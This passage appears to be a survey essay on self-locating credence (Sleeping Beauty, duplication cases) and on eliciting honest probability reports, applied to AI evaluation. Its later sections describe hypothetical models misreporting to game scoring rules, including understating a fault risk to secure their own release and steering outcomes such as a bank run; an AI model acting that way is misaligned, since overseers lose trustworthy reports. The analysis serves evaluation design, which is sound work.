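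To support equivalent information, Barlow imagines identical people in numbered cells. An outside observer chooses one cell in advance and telephones it, and someone answers. The observer now knows that the cell is occupied. The person inside knew which cell would get the call, so she now knows where she is. They can tell each other everything they know, so it is hard to see why they should disagree about the coin.

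If Beauty is a Lewisian halfer, she must raise her probability for Heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, even if the experimenters will not toss the fair coin until that night, as in Elga's argument. Lewis accepted this consequence, but few later writers have.

### An example against the Halfer Rule

Many double halfers follow what Briggs calls the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty eliminates the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, ignoring how many wakings each world contains. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) describes a simple experiment in which the rule gives the wrong answer.

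Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual memory loss in between. The experimenters have tossed two fair coins. They show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees heads. How likely is it that the two coins match?

Her credence that the coins match ought to be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether the other matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, seeing heads rules out only the world with two tails. Three equally likely worlds remain, and the coins match in just one of them, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. Seeing tails has the same effect, so she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall whatever she sees. If someone later tells her what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day it is. This second change is especially hard to defend, because nobody has altered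 her memory in the meantime.

The rule treats "I see heads now" as if it meant "I see heads on at least one of the days". Barlow finds the same mistake in a cosmology paper by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose a universe goes through 1,000 cycles. On one theory, every cycle is red, and on a rival theory, one is red and 999 are blue. Observers in some cycle see red. By Hartle and Srednicki's formula, the rival theory keeps a probability of about 1/2 if nearly every cycle has observers, since somebody sees red on either theory. Barlow's corrected figure is 1/1,001 for both thirders and Lewisian halfers.

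Halfers can avoid the mistake by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world, as the self-sampling assumption requires. Beauty is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, and has an even chance of seeing heads if they differ, so her credence that the coins match is 1/2. But suppose the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. She now sees heads at every waking, and the same method gives 1/3. What she should believe on seeing heads therefore depends on what the experimenters would have done on a tails day, even though she knows that today isn't one. Conitzer points out that thirders avoid this problem because they answer 1/2 in both versions.

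Self-sampling can also set two well-informed people against each other. In an example by the philosopher John Pittard, which Barlow analyses, four people go to sleep and the experimenters secretly pick one as the "Waker". They then wake three pairs in turn, so that the Waker meets each of the others once, and everyone forgets each meeting. Suppose Ann wakes and sees Bea. One of them must be the Waker, and by symmetry each should give herself a credence of 1/2. But a halfer who reasons by self-sampling gives the following weights:

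- Ann is the Waker and this is her meeting with Bea: 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.
- Bea is the Waker, so this is Ann's only meeting: 1/4.

Ann therefore has a credence of 1/4 that she is the Waker and 3/4 that Bea is. Bea reasons the same way and has a credence of 1/4 that she is the Waker and 3/4 that Ann is. They still disagree after talking it over. Pittard accepts this result. An evaluator who adopted self-sampling as the standard would have to mark both answers as correct.

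Thirders also face a problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. If one of two equally plausible theories implies that the universe contains vastly more observers than the other does, a thirder is almost certain of that theory before anyone has made a measurement. The thirder should then blame any contrary result on experimental error. Bostrom rejects the thirder's method for this reason, but Barlow considers the halfer's difficulties more immediate.

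### Halfing without denying the evidence

Most arguments for 1/3 concern what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes. Schwarz accepts these arguments in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025). Given only the set-up, the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday are equally likely. Being awake rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, so each of the other three has a probability of 1/3. Yet Schwarz thinks Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2. He rejects evidentialism, the view that rational beliefs depend only on one's present evidence, and asks how Beauty's Sunday beliefs should change overnight, given that she may be about to lose information.

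He judges a change of belief by its expected accuracy. Before the change, the thinker considers how accurate the new beliefs would be in each possible case, and weights the cases by her current credences. The argument then has four steps:

1. The new beliefs should be accurate about the time when Beauty will hold them. On Sunday she is certain that she will next wake on Monday. If only that waking counts, she should give Heads 1/2 and be certain that it is Monday, like a steadfast halfer.
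2. After Tails, however, she will hold the same beliefs again on Tuesday, and certainty that it is Monday will then be badly wrong. Schwarz holds that if one change of belief takes effect at two times, its accuracy at both should count equally. A Beauty who knew that the coin would land Tails should therefore be undecided between Monday and Tuesday.
3. The same standard must apply however the coin lands. One might think that Beauty can ignore Tuesday if the coin in fact lands Heads, since nobody will then interfere with her memory. But if the standard could depend on the coin in this way, she ought to be certain of Heads whenever it lands Heads, and she could manage that only by luck.
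4. The Heads waking gets a weight of 1/2, and the two Tails wakings share the other half, with 1/4 each. Under any proper measure of accuracy, the best credences equal these weights, so Beauty should give Heads 1/2 and Monday 3/4.

The fourth step averages the two accuracies after Tails. Adding them would give 1/3 instead, as in Kierland and Monton's calculation. Kierland and Monton consider both averaging and adding permissible, but Schwarz argues that averaging is right. He imagines Fred, whose body a machine will destroy overnight and rebuild on one moon if a coin lands heads, or on two moons if it lands tails. Adding would raise Fred's credence in tails to 2/3 while he slept, even though nothing would surprise him when he woke. Like Kierland and Monton, Schwarz also objects that adding would make people ever more confident in any theory on which they constantly split, such as the many-worlds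 interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Schwarz also objects to totals because, if accuracy scores are positive, a crowd of badly misinformed people can have a better total than one well-informed person. If the scores are negative, a single misinformed person can beat a well-informed crowd. This matters less for Beauty, because her beliefs don't affect how many times she wakes, so adding a constant to every score would change her total but not which credence does best.

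When Beauty learns that it is Monday, the same method raises her credence in Heads to 2/3, so Schwarz is a Lewisian halfer. He grants that a bookmaker can exploit her, and attributes this to her being in a situation where she can't be ideally rational.

The argument that the evidence supports 1/3 may not apply to copies. In that argument, Beauty still exists on Heads and Tuesday but is asleep. If Fred's coin lands heads, there is no Fred on the second moon, and Schwarz suggests that Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2. A session that never runs is more like the missing Fred than the sleeping Beauty. But Barlow's telephone argument for 1/3 doesn't require anyone to be asleep. An outside observer can pick a machine in advance, check whether a session is running on it, and share that information with the session.

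Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, also questions whether indistinguishable copies should always divide their credence equally. Suppose you build a living duplicate of your own brain in a vat. On Monday, before you finish, you are confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and everything happens as you expected. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person, even if your evidence now fits being the duplicate equally well, because you have learned nothing that you previously thought relevant. If you divided your credence equally instead, you could manipulate your own beliefs. For example, if you feared that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could have someone make 100 duplicates of you with harmless lumps, and then feel confident that yours was harmless.

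Remaining confident of being the original after duplication conflicts with Elga's verdict on Dr. Evil, and it leaves the duplicate confident and wrong. Let c be their shared credence in being the original. The original's Brier penalty is (1 − c)² and the duplicate's is c². The original's penalty is lowest at c = 1, but the sum of the two is lowest at c = 1/2. The same choice arises if an engineer copies a real conversation halfway through and continues the copy as a test. Keeping the earlier belief that the conversation is real gives the original run its best score, but if an evaluator weights both runs equally, a report of 50% gives the best combined score.

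### What Beauty should think while dreaming

In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that the traditional form of Lewisian halfing is inconsistent. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday morning, however the coin lands, and reasons as well in her dreams as she does awake. The experimenters always erase her memories of Monday, so while dreaming she can't tell which day it is.

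Her credence in Heads during the dream should be 1/2. Lewis held that waking up gives Beauty no relevant evidence about the coin, and the dreaming Beauty has the same evidence as the waking one except that nobody has woken her yet. Part of that 1/2 must go to Heads and Tuesday, since nothing in the dream rules it out. Her credence in Heads and Monday, x, is therefore less than 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out Heads and Tuesday, and by the usual rule for learning from evidence her credence in Heads becomes

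x / (x + ½).

This is less than 1/2 whenever x is less than 1/2. If x is 0.4, for example, it is about 0.44. Ackermans gets exactly 1/3 by also assuming that the dreaming Beauty thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely and treats the day and the coin as independent. Then x = 1/4, and her credence in Heads on waking is ¼ / (¼ + ½) = 1/3.

Halfers have several possible replies. A steadfast halfer can say that Beauty is certain it is Monday even in her dream, but a Lewisian halfer can't, because Beauty's credence in Heads would then never rise to 2/3.

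A halfer might instead say that the usual rule doesn't apply, because Beauty can learn that the experimenters have woken her but can't learn that they haven't. Ackermans answers with a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads you will die in five seconds, unless today is June 1. You survive. By the usual rule you should now be about 97% sure of tails, but the alternative rule the halfer needs gives you a credence of 1/2 in "heads, and it's June 1".

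A third reply is that the original Beauty doesn't dream, or that rules of rationality apply only to people who are awake. Ackermans points out that philosophers often apply these rules to artificial intelligence and to teams of scientists, which are never awake in the ordinary sense. Having dreamt is also no evidence about the coin, so an evidentialist should give the same answer with and without dreams. And a Beauty who never dreams can still work out what she would have believed in a dream. If those beliefs would have been better, it is unclear why she shouldn't adopt them.

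Schwarz can resist this argument more easily, because he isn't an evidentialist and because in his version the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after Tails. If the coin landed Heads, a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday would remember Monday. A dreaming Beauty who remembers nothing since Sunday can therefore rule out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, so the argument fails. Ackermans objects that on Schwarz's rule the timing of the memory loss changes the answer even if Beauty doesn't dream.

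| Version of the problem | When the experimenters erase Beauty's memory | Credence in Heads on Schwarz's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only after Tails | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, however the coin lands | 1/3 |
| Elga | Monday night, and also Tuesday night after Tails | 3/7 |

The differences come from Wednesday, when the experiment is over. In Lewis's version, if the coin landed Heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, so her Wednesday beliefs also come directly from her Sunday ones. The average after Heads now covers two days, Monday and Wednesday. The weight of the Monday waking after Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as for each Tails waking, and the answer becomes 1/3. Yet Beauty knows on Monday that it isn't Wednesday, and what she will remember on Wednesday seems to have no bearing on the coin.

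Ackermans strengthens the point with a Beauty who wakes a million times after Tails. On every day except the first two, the experimenters immediately tell her the date, so she knows that the coin landed Tails. These wakings make up almost all of the average after Tails, so the two at which she is unsure barely affect it. Schwarz's rule therefore implies that she should be 99.9998% sure of Heads at those two wakings.

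The obvious repair is to average only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. Ackermans shows that this gives 1/2 in all three versions if she doesn't dream. If she dreams in Lewis's version, it gives 1/3, so a halfer who adopts the repaired rule can at least explain why dreams matter. But Ackermans argues that someone who cares about accuracy should also care about the accuracy of later beliefs. Suppose that on Monday, soon after Beauty wakes, the experimenters tell her what day it is. If her beliefs before and after the announcement count equally, the best credence in Heads on waking is about 0.42 under the Brier score. Adding accuracies instead of averaging them gives 1/3 whether or not the later beliefs count.

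The 0.42 figure is less damaging than the million wakings, because it depends on the choice of score and on giving both stages equal weight. Schwarz also has a reason not to look further ahead. Suppose a coin tossed tonight decides whether you die soon after waking or live for many years. If you judged tonight's change of belief by the average accuracy of all your future beliefs, you should wake up confident that you are about to die, because tomorrow morning's belief would be a large share of your future beliefs in a short life and a tiny share in a long one. Schwarz admits he has no fully general rule. The million wakings suggest he needs one, because his rule already goes wrong when applied only to the beliefs that come directly from Sunday's.

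### Whether any answer is correct

The views discussed so far all assume that there is a rational way to divide credence among one's possible positions. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher Emily Adlam denies this for pure self-locating uncertainty, where all the positions are in the same possible world.

Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* describes a machine that replaces you with seven duplicates, each with a different hair colour. Before you look in a mirror, you can bet on the colour of your hair. If you want the duplicates to win as much as possible in total, you should bet as if each colour had probability 1/7. But if you know that the red-haired duplicate will die before she can spend her winnings, you may prefer to help only the other six, and bet as if red had probability 0 and every other colour 1/6. Rationality doesn't tell you which duplicates to care about, but once you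 have decided, your credences follow, and no experiment could show that they are wrong.

In general, if you give duplicate i's winnings a weight of cᵢ, you should act as if your probability of being that duplicate were cᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The formula for the best report in advance has the same form, but its weights come from how an evaluator scores you rather than from what you care about. Ordinary probabilities don't follow from your goals in this way, since deciding to win as much as possible at dice doesn't tell you how often a die lands on six.

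Adlam doubts that there is a reason for equal credences that has nothing to do with goals. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, rather than 1/2 to "one" and 1/2 to "not one", because we know something about how people throw dice. But no process places you in one of your duplicates, so no physical fact favours counting by duplicates over counting by, say, body mass.

*Against Self-Location* also replies to the coma case in Elga's argument about Al and his duplicate. Once one of the two men is in a coma, only two possibilities remain, and they belong to different possible worlds, so the uncertainty is no longer pure. Adlam accepts Elga's 10% for heads in that case, but denies that we can infer anything from it about the conditional credences of a man who is still unsure which of two people he is.

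She sets Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but she adds in a footnote that her view supports double halfing. For mixed cases, she favours first giving each possible world a credence on ordinary grounds, then letting people divide that credence among the positions in that world as they like. One method she recommends for the first step, Christopher Meacham's, is a form of the Halfer Rule, so Conitzer's two-coin example is a problem for this part of her view, though her claim about pure uncertainty doesn't depend on it.

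If Adlam is right, there is no correct self-locating credence for an honest model to report. Suppose a model knows that its current session is one of 1,000 with the same text, 50 of which are tests. If it cares equally about all of them, it would report a 5% probability of being in a test. If it cares only about sessions with real users, because it thinks that nothing it does in a test affects anyone, it could report 0%. Either report could be sincere, but people who took 0% to mean that there were no tests would be misled, so an honest model would also have to say how it weights the sessions. Adlam similarly thinks that people who argue that we probably live in a simulation should state that conclusion only for those who care equally about all their subjectively identical copies.

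Adlam's article is due to appear in the 2027 volume of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, and there seem to be no published replies yet. In it, she answers an earlier argument by Builes, who points out that if you favour one position over another, your indistinguishable twin will favour the same one, so the two of you will disagree about who is where. Builes thinks this disagreement shows a mistake. Adlam responds that it does so only if there was a uniquely rational answer.

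A critic could also say that we may ignore a duplicate's winnings but must care whether its beliefs are true. Adlam considers a version of this objection and replies that such a duty, even if it existed, would fix the credences by itself and leave nothing for evidence to confirm. That seems right, but a good argument for caring equally about every copy's accuracy would still be a good argument for 5%.

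### What an evaluator can score without taking sides

An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by replacing the self-locating question "Is this session a test?" with "If an auditor picks one of the sessions with this text at random, how likely is it to be a test?" The auditor's random pick is a real process that determines the probability. If 50 of 1,000 such sessions are tests, even Adlam would accept 5%.

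When the number of sessions is unknown, the evaluator must also say how the auditor picks a run. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 tests and either 1,000 or 99,000 real runs. If the auditor always picks exactly one run, the probability that it is a test is 25.5%, which is the halfer's figure. If every run has the same one-in-a-billion chance of being picked, and the auditor reports having picked one, the probability is about 2.0%, which is the thirder's figure. Each figure is correct for the selection method that produces it.

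The evaluator could also tell the model to use a particular rule, either count-weighting or averaging, and check whether the model follows it. Under either rule, the question becomes arithmetic with a single correct answer. A good score shows that the model can apply the rule but doesn't show that it believes the result.

Coherence is harder to test without favoring one position. An evaluator could ask Beauty for her credence in Heads, her credence in Monday, and the credence in Heads she would have on learning that it is Monday. Since a Heads waking is always on Monday, the first number should equal the product of the other two. Thirders pass with 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, Lewisian halfers with 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and steadfast halfers with 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. A double halfer who gives Monday 3/4 fails, because 3/4 × 1/2 is 3/8, not 1/2. But she would reply that the test assumes a definition of conditional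 probability that double halfers reject.

The evaluator can also choose questions on which the methods nearly agree. Barlow shows that thirders and halfers get similar results when there are many observers and their number depends on many independent events. Suppose there are 1,000 real runs of a text, and each of 10,000 engineers independently has a 10% chance of running it once as a test. Weighting by the number of runs gives a 50% probability that a run is a test, and averaging gives 49.99%. A copy that knows these figures and answers 10% is wrong by either method.

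## Reporters with a stake in the answer: theory and experiments with people

When an auditor picks at random, a question about tests has a definite answer, but a copy still needs a reason to state it. A proper scoring rule provides that reason only if the reporter cares only about its expected score and can't affect the outcome. People often violate both conditions. For example, a shareholder who forecasts a company's profits wants them to be high, and publishing the forecast may change how customers and lenders treat the company.

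### Hedging

Suppose an evaluator asks a reporter for the probability of an event and pays them £8 × (1 − Brier score). The reporter thinks the event is 50% likely and will also receive £19 from somebody else if it happens.

| Report | Total if the event happens | Total if it doesn't | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £25.00 | £6.00 | £15.50 |
| 25% | £22.50 | £7.50 | £15.00 |

A reporter who values every pound equally still does best to report 50%, because the £19 doesn't depend on the report. A risk-averse reporter may prefer to report 25%. Doing so costs 50p on average but pays £1.50 more if the £19 doesn't arrive, so it works like insurance. If the reporter's utility is the logarithm of the total, the best report is exactly 25%.

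The weighting formula explains why. Let v₁ be the value to the reporter, at the best report, of an extra pound if the event happens, and v₀ its value if the event doesn't happen. These values act as the weights of the two outcomes, so

reported odds = true odds × v₁/v₀.

With logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth 1/22.5 to someone with £22.50 and 1/7.5 to someone with £7.50. The ratio is 1/3, so true odds of 1 to 1 become reported odds of 1 to 3.

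Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied reporters with a financial stake in the event, both in theory and in the laboratory, and found complex distortions in their reports. But risk-averse people also hedge without an outside stake. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so will get a larger payment if it happens than if it doesn't. An extra pound is worth less to them when the payment is larger, so they shift their report towards 50%. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a review of methods for eliciting beliefs, cite evidence of this pattern from several laboratories.

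Experimenters can try to shrink the bias by paying very little. Armantier and Treich proved that this works only if people become more reluctant to risk a given share of their money as the sums grow. Their subjects behaved this way, and showed less bias when the payments were low. Another approach is to measure the bias and correct for it. Schlag and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first reported probabilities for throws of ten-sided dice. The experimenters compared each person's reports with the known chances and used the differences to correct that person's later reports. But many people reported 50% for a whole range of chances, and no correction can recover which chance in that range a report of 50% stands for.

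Many economists now pay reporters with a chance of winning a prize. Instead of receiving £8 × (1 − Brier score), the reporter wins £8 with probability 1 − Brier score. The reporter either wins or doesn't, so only the overall chance of winning matters, and an honest report maximises it whatever the reporter's attitude to risk. This doesn't solve the problem of the outside £19, because an £8 prize is worth less to a risk-averse person who has just received £19 than to one who hasn't.

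### Payments whose value depends on the truth

A stake needn't involve money. Democrats and Republicans often give very different probabilities for the result of an election. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that they may really disagree, or may be exaggerating in favour of their own side. If a supporter enjoys a prize more after a victory, v₁ is greater than v₀ and the best report overstates the chance of victory. A report of 60% could come from any of these people:

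| Credence in victory | Value of the prize after victory, compared with after defeat | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 60% | equal | 60% |
| 75% | half | 60% |

Offering them more bets wouldn't tell them apart. The expected utility of a bet is q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₀, where q is the person's credence in victory, and u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the bet's payoffs after victory and defeat. If we replace q with any other credence q′, and multiply u₁ by q/q′ and u₀ by (1 − q)/(1 − q′), the expected utility of every bet stays the same, so the person makes the same choices. Economists say that such choices don't *identify* the belief. In practice, experimenters assume that a prize is worth the same in both cases, and all the standard payment schemes depend on that assumption.

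Identifying the belief requires information about v₁/v₀ that doesn't come from bets on the event. Tsakas reviews some proposals for getting it. If there is an upper limit to how much anyone can value money, estimates approach the true belief as the payments grow, but the experimenter would have to pay enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones. If the hidden stake is itself a sum of money, the experimenter can measure it first and then correct the report, but this takes a lot of extra data.

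Tsakas settles for finding out the direction of the error, which takes just one more choice. The experimenter needs some action that makes the event a little more likely, such as a donation to the candidate's campaign. After reporting a probability, the subject chooses between two coin tosses:

- **Risky option.** Heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither.
- **Hedging option.** Heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the donation.

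Both options give the prize and the donation a 50% chance each, so liking money or the candidate is no reason to prefer either one. They differ only in whether the prize and the donation come together. If the donation raises the chance of victory by d, which the experimenter doesn't need to know, the risky option is better by ½ × d × (v₁ − v₀), where v₁ and v₀ are now the values of the prize with and without a victory. A subject who picks the risky option therefore values the prize more after a victory, and has reported too high a probability. One who picks the hedging option has reported too low a probability, and one who is indifferent has reported honestly.

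A copy could have payoffs of this kind when an evaluator asks whether its session is a test. If the copy cares half as much about its score in tests as in real sessions, it will report 33% when its credence that it is in a test is 50%, just as it would if the evaluator scored tests half as often. Tsakas's extra choice can't be used directly here, because the evaluator can't make a session that has already begun more likely to be a test. The extra choice could work for the question about an auditor's random pick, because the evaluator can add tests before the auditor picks.

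### Reports that change the outcome

Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that can affect the event. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability the forecaster assigns to the event given that it has made that report.

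Suppose a developer asks a model how likely the company is to release it, and managers act on the answer, so that the chance of release is 24% plus 0.4 times the probability the model reports. The only honest report is then 40%, since 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4.

| Report | Actual chance of release | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 0.240 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
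| 60% | 48% | 0.264 |

The model gets its best score by reporting 20%, even though it correctly predicts that the chance of release will then be 32%. A low report improves its expected score because it makes release less likely, and events with a probability far from 50% are easier to predict. When influence is linear, as it is here, and the best report under the Brier score lies strictly between 0 and 100%, that report differs from the resulting probability by the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. Here the difference is 0.4 × 30, or 12 percentage points.

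Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations with exactly one honest report in which a different report scores better. Under mild assumptions about how influence varies from case to case, the best report is almost never exactly honest unless it lies at an extreme. If the question has two possible answers and the evaluator knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, some rule will make the error as small as the evaluator likes. But any such rule rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so the evaluator might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

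There can also be more than one honest report. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the prediction. Because of how readers react, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest reports. But the AI gets its lowest expected Brier score, 0.054, by reporting 100%, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%. An honest report of 10% or 90% has an expected score of 0.09. A forecaster that optimizes only its score would therefore make a bank run almost certain, even though it could have honestly reported 10%.

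One solution is to make the forecaster treat the outcome as fixed when it chooses a report, then repeat the process. In the release example, a report of 0% leads to a 24% chance of release. The next report is therefore 24%, which raises the chance to 33.6%, and later reports approach the honest 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several kinds of repeated training lead to such fixed points. The forecaster's starting point determines which one it reaches, even if another would earn a better score.

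Other proposals change what the evaluator does. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) is about decision-makers who ask what would happen under each option and then choose one. Earlier work showed that they can get accurate answers by giving every option some chance of being picked. The paper instead proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

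A report can also affect how many copies exist to receive a score. Suppose a model must state the probability that it has a certain fault, and the developer releases the model only if the answer is 10% or less. If the model is released, 1,000 copies answer the same question; otherwise, only one does. The report doesn't affect whether the fault exists.

| Credence in the fault | Report | Copies | Total Brier penalty | Total reward if each copy earns 1 − Brier score |
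|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,000 | 170 | 830 |
| 5% | 5% | 1,000 | 47.5 | 952.5 |
| 5% | 11% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A model that minimizes its total penalty has an incentive to exaggerate a 5% risk to 11%, which prevents its release. A model that maximizes its total reward has an incentive to understate a 20% risk as 10%, which secures its release. Subtracting penalties from 1 to turn them into rewards makes no difference when the number of copies is fixed, but here it reverses the incentive. Averaging over the copies makes honest reporting the best strategy again. The average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report of 20% and 0.17 for a dishonest 10%, and it is lower for an honest 5% than for a dishonest 11%.

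### Explaining the payments to people

The lottery payment is meant to make honest reporting the best strategy for anyone who wants to win the prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do report honestly under it. They ran several versions of an experiment with about 60 students in each. In each of ten rounds, the students learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one. They then had to report the probability of red, so a correct answer only required repeating the number on the screen. The experimenters told everyone that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning $8, but varied what else the students knew about the payments.

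| What students knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Those chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives in detail nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the extra errors were towards 50%. The chances of winning shown on the screen make such reports tempting. If the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, while a report of 70% gives 91% and 51%. Reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue. But it can look better to a student, because it adds 15 points if the urn is blue and loses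 only 5 if it is red. One student reported 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

In another version, the students saw their chances of winning only at the end of each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to about 34% in the last two. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who made them, which fits the theory behind the lottery payment but leaves the errors unexplained. Danz and colleagues also offered people the same lotteries without asking for a probability, and most didn't choose the one with the best overall chance of winning. The problem is therefore how people respond to these incentives, not just how they report probabilities.

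The pattern also appeared in a more usual task, in which the students had to work out a probability after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was neither near 50% nor near certainty, they reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases with full information about the payments and 2.9% without it. Danz and colleagues also retested a well-known finding from an earlier study, that men were more confident than women of winning a contest in adding numbers and that this helped to explain why more men chose to compete. They found the same when they withheld the payment details. When they gave the details, the gap in stated confidence disappeared, though men still competed more.

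Payment can still help. The students who gave the most accurate reports also stood to win $8, and Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with a reason to be honest gave better reports than people without one. A credible promise that honesty pays, without the table of winning chances, seems to work best.

### Drivers who forget the first exit

Sleeping Beauty's position is hard to recreate in a laboratory because experimenters can't easily make people forget a decision. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, considered inducing such forgetting impossible with standard methods, so they had two people play the absent-minded driver together, one at each exit, without telling them which exit was theirs. When the experimenters kept changing the pairs, behaviour came close to the best plan a driver could make in advance. But a player who shares a payoff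 with a stranger may choose differently from one who has forgotten an earlier decision.

Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, found a way to make individual players forget. They recruited 54 students in busy places and had them use handheld computers to match letters while deciding whether to leave a highway or stay on it. There were 30 rounds of five seconds each. Each map appeared twice, with the student's first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. A later memory test showed that the method worked. When the first and last maps are excluded, students correctly identified an average of 7.5 of 14 maps as old or new, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

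On one map, the first exit paid $1, the second $5 and the end of the road $2. About 65% of students took the first exit, which paid the least, and only 14% reached the $5. Later, without time pressure, the students chose a single instruction for both exits. More than half planned to stay on the road in this phase, although they had taken the first exit when driving. This looks like the conflict that Piccione and Rubinstein described, in which a driver at an exit wants to abandon a good plan. But some students must have left for other reasons, because 64% also took the first exit on a map that paid $2, $5 and $4, where neither the best plan nor the reasoning at an exit favours leaving.

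Levati, Uhl and Zultan, in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, removed the time limit and let people randomise. Their 144 participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each exit. In the planning stage, participants filled one urn for both exits. In the driving stage, they saw each map twice, among more than 140 decisions, and filled an urn each time. On all ten maps where theory predicts a conflict, they gave "continue" a lower probability when driving than when planning, on average 69% of the planned probability.

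In another version, the computer randomly decided which of a participant's two choices applied to which exit, so remembering a map was no help. The probability of driving on was then 85% of the planned one. Levati and colleagues also asked some participants to guess which exit they were at. The guesses were no better than a coin toss, yet people who guessed the second exit were more likely to leave. They partly acted as if they knew where they were, which no theory of rational choice recommends. The experiments support the prediction that drivers will depart from their plans, but they don't show that people do so because they reason as the theory describes.

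### Which findings could apply to AI systems

The formulas for hedging, state-dependent payoffs and self-fulfilling reports apply to any person or AI system that chooses its reports to maximise expected utility, but they don't show whether a given model does this. A model has no reason to hedge if it simply states its credence, or if it is risk-neutral and its utility depends only on its score.

The students struggled with lottery payments partly because of the arithmetic. The calculator reduced false reports and removed students' tendency to shift their reports towards 50%, and it most helped those who did well on a test of careful reasoning. A model that can multiply the chances doesn't need the calculator, but the Brier score would still give it only a weak incentive to be precise. An evaluator could run the same comparison on a model by asking it about known probabilities with and without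 the payment table.

Experiments with people used noise, time pressure and overloaded memory to make them forget. An evaluator of AI systems doesn't need these methods, because separate sessions normally share no memory. The evaluator can ask a model which report all its copies should give, put the same question to the copies individually, and compare the answers. Any difference would have to come from the model's reasoning or from clues in the text, because a fresh session has no partial memory of the first exit.

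## Experiments on the probabilities language models state

An evaluator who compares the numbers a model gives in different sessions learns about its credences only if it has credences and the numbers express them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine both conditions and defend three claims:

1. Researchers who say that a model is 75% confident of something generally mean it literally.
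2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
3. Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may give the wrong answer.

Their main argument for the first claim is that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence. A model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, and researchers who worry about this must think the model has confidence of its own to report.

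In the second claim, a credence is a mental state that helps cause behaviour. A model's statement that it is confident is weak evidence of such a state, because training teaches models to imitate what people write. Probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, provide somewhat better evidence. They can classify sentences the model is processing as true or false with better-than-chance accuracy. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe may be detecting something other than a belief, and that beliefs need not come in degrees.

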